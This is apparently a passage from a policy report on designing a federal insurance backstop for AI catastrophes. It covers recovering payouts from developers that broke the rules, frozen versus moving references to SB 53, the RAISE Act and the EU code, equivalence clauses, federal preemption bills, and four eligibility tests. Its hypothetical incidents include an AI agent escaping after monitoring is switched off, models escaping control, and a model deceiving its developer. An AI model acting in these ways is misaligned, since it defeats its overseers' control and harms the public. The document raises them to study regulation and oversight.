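Credit ratings are an imperfect analogy for AI rules. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, no outside company grades developers for a fee, so no rater has a financial reason to be lenient. Yearly audits like those in Illinois would bring AI closer to the credit-rating model, because developers would choose and pay their auditors. Compliance with the state laws also isn't presented as a measure of risk, as credit ratings were. Experts therefore have less reason to mistake eligibility for safety, but a hospital that made that mistake would be relying on much weaker evidence than bond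 investors had. Developers also write their own frameworks, so they could weaken a standard without persuading a rating agency.

Insurers might rely on eligibility instead of checking developers themselves, even though they would still pay the first few hundred million dollars of a loss before the backstop applied. Many investors in triple-A securities relied on the rating despite having their own money at stake. A government could reduce this risk by publishing what eligibility does and doesn't establish, and by letting insurers charge eligible developers very different premiums.

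### A breach discovered after a loss

The hardest case is when investigators discover after a catastrophe that the developer had broken the rules. The government could cancel the cover, or it could pay the victims and then either recover the money from the developer or charge it higher contributions in later years.

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of losses above the lower layers, and the developer has $2 billion left after paying its share of those layers. If the developer had complied, the backstop would have paid the whole $10 billion. The table assumes higher contributions of $100 million a year for ten years.

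| | Victims receive | Developer pays | Government's net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the cover | $2 billion | $2 billion | Nothing |
| Pay and recover | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Pay and raise contributions | $10 billion | $1 billion, if it survives | At least $9 billion |

Cancelling the cover costs the developer as much as recovering the money from it, so either gives it the same financial reason to comply. But cancellation leaves victims $8 billion short. If the developer had $50 billion, victims could eventually collect everything from it even after a cancellation, though they would have to sue and wait.

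Recovery, where the backstop pays victims and then reclaims the money from a developer that broke the law, is therefore the better main rule. Britain already uses a version of it for cars. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, an insurer generally has to pay an injured third party even if the driver broke the policy's terms, and can often reclaim the money from the driver. Recovery would also make regulators less reluctant to find that a developer broke the law, because victims would no longer lose money as a result.

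The government should recover its full payout only for some breaches. If publishing a transparency report one day late could cost a developer $2 billion, the developer would have a strong reason to hide the delay. Full recovery makes more sense when the breach contributed to the accident or the developer concealed the breach. If a developer switched off its monitoring and an AI agent escaped that month, the government could require the developer to prove that the monitoring would have made no difference. Charging higher contributions is a better response to smaller breaches, especially those the developer reported before the loss.

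When the government seeks repayment from a developer, its claim should rank behind those of any victims whose losses exceed the backstop's limit, or it would take money they need. If the backstop reinsures insurers, the government may have no contract with the developer, so the developer would have to agree to repayment as a condition of its insurance policy.

Neither recovery nor higher contributions will do much to deter a developer with so few assets that a large claim would bankrupt it. The government would need to collect money from such a company before an accident, perhaps through a deposit that the company forfeits if it seriously breaks the rules.

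## How a backstop law could refer to the rules

The backstop law has to identify the rules before a government can penalise a developer for breaking them. Congress could offer cover to "any developer that complies with SB 53", but California may later amend SB 53, or a court may strike it down.

### Frozen and moving references

A frozen reference adopts a text as it stood on a fixed date, such as "SB 53 as in force on January 1, 2027". A moving reference also adopts later amendments.

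A frozen reference can quickly go out of date. The March 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act repealed the whole original text, according to the New York State Senate. If Congress had passed a backstop law in January 2026 with a frozen reference to the original Act, complying with the ban on unreasonably risky releases would still be a condition of cover, although New York had abandoned the ban. The backstop agency would have to work out alone what "unreasonable" meant. With a moving reference, the ban would have dropped out of the federal test without a vote in Congress.

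A moving reference also gives another government control over federal money. Suppose California later repeals the framework duty to keep AI companies in the state. Developers with no framework would then qualify for the backstop, and taxpayers across the country would pay for their accidents. California could also tighten its law and exclude developers that Congress meant to cover. A moving reference to the EU code would give European officials similar power.

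A backstop law that fixes the version of SB 53 it refers to would also have to fix the version of each developer's framework, because developers write those frameworks themselves and can change them. It could use the version on file when cover begins and require the developer to get the agency's consent before weakening it.

Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, which promotes private verification of AI systems, opposes fixed rules altogether. He said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and called for a competitive market of verifiers. But verifiers need a standard to check against, so someone still has to decide which version of that standard applies.

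### Delegation

The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress. Congress can leave details to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. The test is lenient, and the Supreme Court hasn't struck down a federal law for giving an agency too much power since 1935.

The Court has been stricter about power given to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme even though a private company calculates the budget, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision.

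Courts have tended to uphold federal laws that refer to state law. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that applies state criminal law on military bases and other federal land, including crimes that states create after the statute's passage. A backstop law that refers to SB 53, including its future amendments, would therefore probably be upheld too. However, the statute in *Sharpnack* applies each state's law only to federal land inside that state, whereas a backstop could make a Texas developer's eligibility for federal cover depend on California law.

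The EU code is the riskiest of the three to follow automatically as it changes. In 2006, a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, as binding US law, partly because doing so would raise serious questions about delegating lawmaking power. A developer excluded from the backstop could make the same objection to a European revision of the code.

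Federal agencies usually avoid the problem by adopting outside standards one edition at a time. Under the Office of the Federal Register's rules, an agency must identify the edition it is adopting, and later editions don't apply until the agency adopts them. But agencies fall behind, and some American workplace safety rules still refer to industry standards from the 1960s.

A backstop agency could adopt all three instruments in this way. To keep the adopted texts up to date, Congress could give the agency 180 days to accept or reject each amendment, with the old version in force until the agency decides.

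### The equivalence clause

SB 53 and the RAISE Act already let one government rely on another's rules. In California, according to AGORA's copy of the law, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting. The federal requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The document doesn't have to require reports to California.

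Once the office designates a federal rule, a developer can tell the office that it will follow that rule instead of California's reporting section. The developer then complies with the section to the extent that it meets the federal rule, and breaking the federal rule violates SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

New York's clause works almost the same way, except that developers must send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. That requirement would be worth adopting in a backstop law, because the backstop agency would otherwise depend on another regulator to pass on the reports.

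The clause solves much of the problem with referring to rules that can change. If Congress amended the designated federal rule, California's standard would not drop, as long as the Office of Emergency Services noticed the change.

The clause doesn't make clear whether a "substantially equivalent" rule must give similar protection overall or match every item on the state's list. The difference matters for rules like those in the Great American AI Act, a draft federal law that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident was stricter than the state laws because it did not require actual harm, but weaker because it left out models that deceive their developers to escape controls. California could accept such a rule if equivalence means similar overall protection,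 but probably not if every item has to match.

The answer could also differ between states. A federal deadline of 10 days would be stricter than California's 15 days but looser than New York's 72 hours.

A backstop law could use the same mechanism in the other direction, with a federal agency accepting compliance with a state law or the EU code. It would first have to compare the three instruments. For incident reports, the deadlines would be:

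| Event | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes its developer's control and kills one person | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | No report | 5 days |
| A model deceives its developer outside a test, which shows a much higher risk of catastrophe but harms nobody | 15 days | 72 hours | No deadline unless a listed harm follows |
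| A model permanently disables a power station, causing $200 million of damage and no injuries | No report | No report | 2 days |

The RAISE Act is at least as strict as SB 53 for every event in the table, so a backstop agency could accept a New York report in place of a Californian one. The EU code and the state laws couldn't replace each other, because neither state law requires a report on the stolen weights or the power station, and the code has no deadline for reporting the deception.

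Frameworks are harder to compare than deadlines. CSIS compared nine state, international and industry schemes and found that all of them call for a safety framework, some form of publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. If equivalence required only these four elements, a developer could qualify with a very weak framework. The schemes also differ in their details. The EU code requires measurable risk tiers, unlike the state laws, but often doesn't require developers to publish their frameworks, which the state laws do. An agency would need to decide equivalence separately for each duty and publish its decisions before any loss occurs.

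### Federal moves against state laws

The federal government has tried several times to override or discourage state AI laws. According to CSIS, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them in 2025 but dropped it. In December 2025, an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible funding restrictions for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state AI laws.

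The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said the July version would have taken precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. It would generally have left states to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

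By December the direction had changed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* and found that none would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
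| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Compliance with safety standards set by the government |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Stage in early December | Revised bill | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |

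Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, also wants to leave room for state safeguards.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed expires with it. The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, would expire a month after its introduction unless Congress passed it unusually quickly. Its supporters can reintroduce it in the new Congress.

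If one of them passes, a backstop that relied only on the state laws would look badly out of date. The MONITOR Act would produce a government decision about each advanced model, much like the licences that the nuclear and space schemes rely on. The SAFE AI Act would add the safety standards that the state laws lack, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after enactment, or about January 2029 if the president signed it on July 1, 2027.

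Federal penalties could also give developers more reason to comply. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer that left a violation uncorrected for 60 days could have owed up to $60 million, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53 if a court treated the whole period as one violation.

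A backstop law could prepare for this by requiring compliance with both the rules it names and any later federal law on frontier AI. Congress would control both laws, so this reference to future law would raise no concern about delegation.

### If a court strikes down a state law

An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court could make one unenforceable. Suppose the backstop requires compliance with SB 53 "as in force", and a court then rules that federal law overrides SB 53. A developer could argue that it complies because SB 53 no longer imposes any duties on it. The government could argue that the developer is ineligible because it can't comply with a law that isn't in force.

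A frozen reference avoids this dispute if Congress makes clear that it is adopting SB 53's words as its own condition. A ruling that California lacked the power to impose those duties wouldn't stop Congress from requiring them in return for cover.

The evidence of compliance would still be weaker, because California's Office of Emergency Services would no longer receive incident reports and the attorney general would no longer investigate violations. Developers should therefore file the same documents with the backstop agency from the start.

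A ruling based on freedom of speech would be more damaging, because the First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content. An AI developer could raise a similar objection to publishing its assessments of catastrophic risk. Congress could more easily defend a condition on voluntary cover than a duty imposed on all developers, but a court might still strike the condition down.

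A ruling could also come halfway through a year of cover. The backstop law should keep the original conditions in place until that cover expires, so that neither side gains from the timing.

### Four designs

Congress could combine the three instruments in at least four ways:

- **Any one:** a developer qualifies if it complies with any of the three instruments.
- **All three:** it must comply with both state laws, sign the EU code and follow it.
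- **Strictest duties:** it must meet a combined list that takes the toughest version of each duty.
- **Extended base:** it must meet a fixed set of existing duties, plus minimum content for its framework, outside proof and wider scope.

The any-one test is the most durable, and the all-three test is the most fragile. Suppose each instrument has a 10 percent chance of being repealed or struck down within five years, and that these chances are independent. The probabilities are:

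At least one disappears: 1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27 percent

All three disappear: 0.1^3 = 0.1 percent

The all-three test would lose a rule it depends on about a quarter of the time, while the any-one test would almost always have at least one rule left. But a single federal law could remove both state laws. If that has a 10 percent chance of happening, and the EU code separately has a 10 percent chance of disappearing, the chance of failure becomes 19 percent for the all-three test and 1 percent for the any-one test.

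Durability is worth little if the test admits the wrong companies. Consider four invented applicants:

- **The signatory** is a laboratory with $20 billion in revenue. It has signed the EU code and complies with all three instruments, but it has set lax thresholds. It adds cyber safeguards only when a model can break into a well-defended network in 90 percent of test runs.
- **The refuser** has $30 billion in revenue and complies with both state laws. It won't sign the EU code, but it has strict thresholds and has outsiders test every model.
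- **The small developer** has $200 million in revenue and trained its model with more than 10^26 operations. It publishes the basic transparency report but hasn't tested the model for catastrophic risks. It sells only in the United States.
- **The foreign maker** releases downloadable models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. Before each release, it pays outsiders to remove the safeguards and test what the model can do, and it holds back dangerous models. It obeys the EU's AI Act without signing the code.

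A good test would admit the refuser and the foreign maker but exclude the signatory and the small developer, which are careless, until they improved. The table assumes that a company can comply with a state law only if the law applies to it. This keeps unrelated businesses, such as bakeries, from qualifying.

| Applicant | Any one | All three | Strictest duties | Extended base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
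| Signatory | **Wrongly admitted** | **Wrongly admitted** | **Wrongly admitted** | Excluded until it tightens its thresholds |
| Refuser | Admitted | **Wrongly excluded** | Admitted | Admitted |
| Small developer | **Wrongly admitted** | Excluded | Excluded until it assesses its risks | Excluded until it passes outside tests |
| Foreign maker | **Wrongly excluded** | **Wrongly excluded** | Admitted if it takes on the duties | Admitted, with cover only for unmodified models |

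The any-one and all-three tests each give the wrong result for three of the four applicants. The any-one test admits the small developer because SB 53 requires so little of companies below its revenue threshold. The all-three test excludes it, but only because it hasn't signed the EU code, and that requirement also excludes the careful company that refused to sign. It would also be strange for Congress to make American companies sign a European code to receive American public money.

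The strictest-duties test works much better. It has no revenue threshold, because the EU code has none, and it can let developers qualify by meeting the code's duties without signing it. The foreign maker qualifies because its models are covered by the EU's lower computing threshold.

But "the strictest version of each duty" would be a poor phrase to put in a law, because lawyers could argue over whether New York's short deadline is stricter than the EU's longer list of incidents. Congress would have to write out the combined list, with two days for the power station, 72 hours for the death, five days for the stolen weights, and so on. No legislature has debated that combination. The signatory would also still pass the test, because all three instruments let a developer choose its own thresholds.

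The extended base is the only design that excludes the signatory. Congress or the agency would copy the common duties, including writing a framework, assessing risks before release and reporting incidents, into the backstop's own rules. Every framework would also need measurable tiers, a minimum level of safeguards for each tier, and a point at which the developer must hold back a model. The agency would set the minimum safeguards and assign outsiders to test the model and audit the developer's records. Developers could reuse much of their existing paperwork, because the agency would accept EU or state documents wherever it had found the duties equivalent.

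The table assumes that the agency sets good minimum levels and can check them, which makes this design look better than it is. If the agency chose a test that measured the wrong thing, it could exclude the refuser for using a better method and admit a company that had learned to pass the test. The agency would also need enough staff to keep up with new models. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about a proposal to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess models before release, saying the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's capacity. It adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry.

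Legislators would have to decide whether small developers must take part. In a voluntary scheme, the agency can require the same safety duties of every applicant, whatever its revenue. A compulsory scheme needs a threshold, and research spending may be a better one than revenue, because a start-up can train a frontier model before it has many customers but not without spending a lot of money. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tied its coverage to "substantial" investment in AI research and development, according to a statement by Representative Scott Franklin carried by Capitol Releases.

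Any design that admits the foreign maker needs special terms for it. Once people have downloaded its model, the maker can't withdraw the model or see most of what they do with it, so the maker could meet every reporting deadline just because it never hears about incidents. The extended base therefore limits cover to unmodified models, so that the government doesn't insure versions whose safeguards others have removed. The government might also struggle to recover money from a company with no American assets, so it would have to collect a deposit before cover began.
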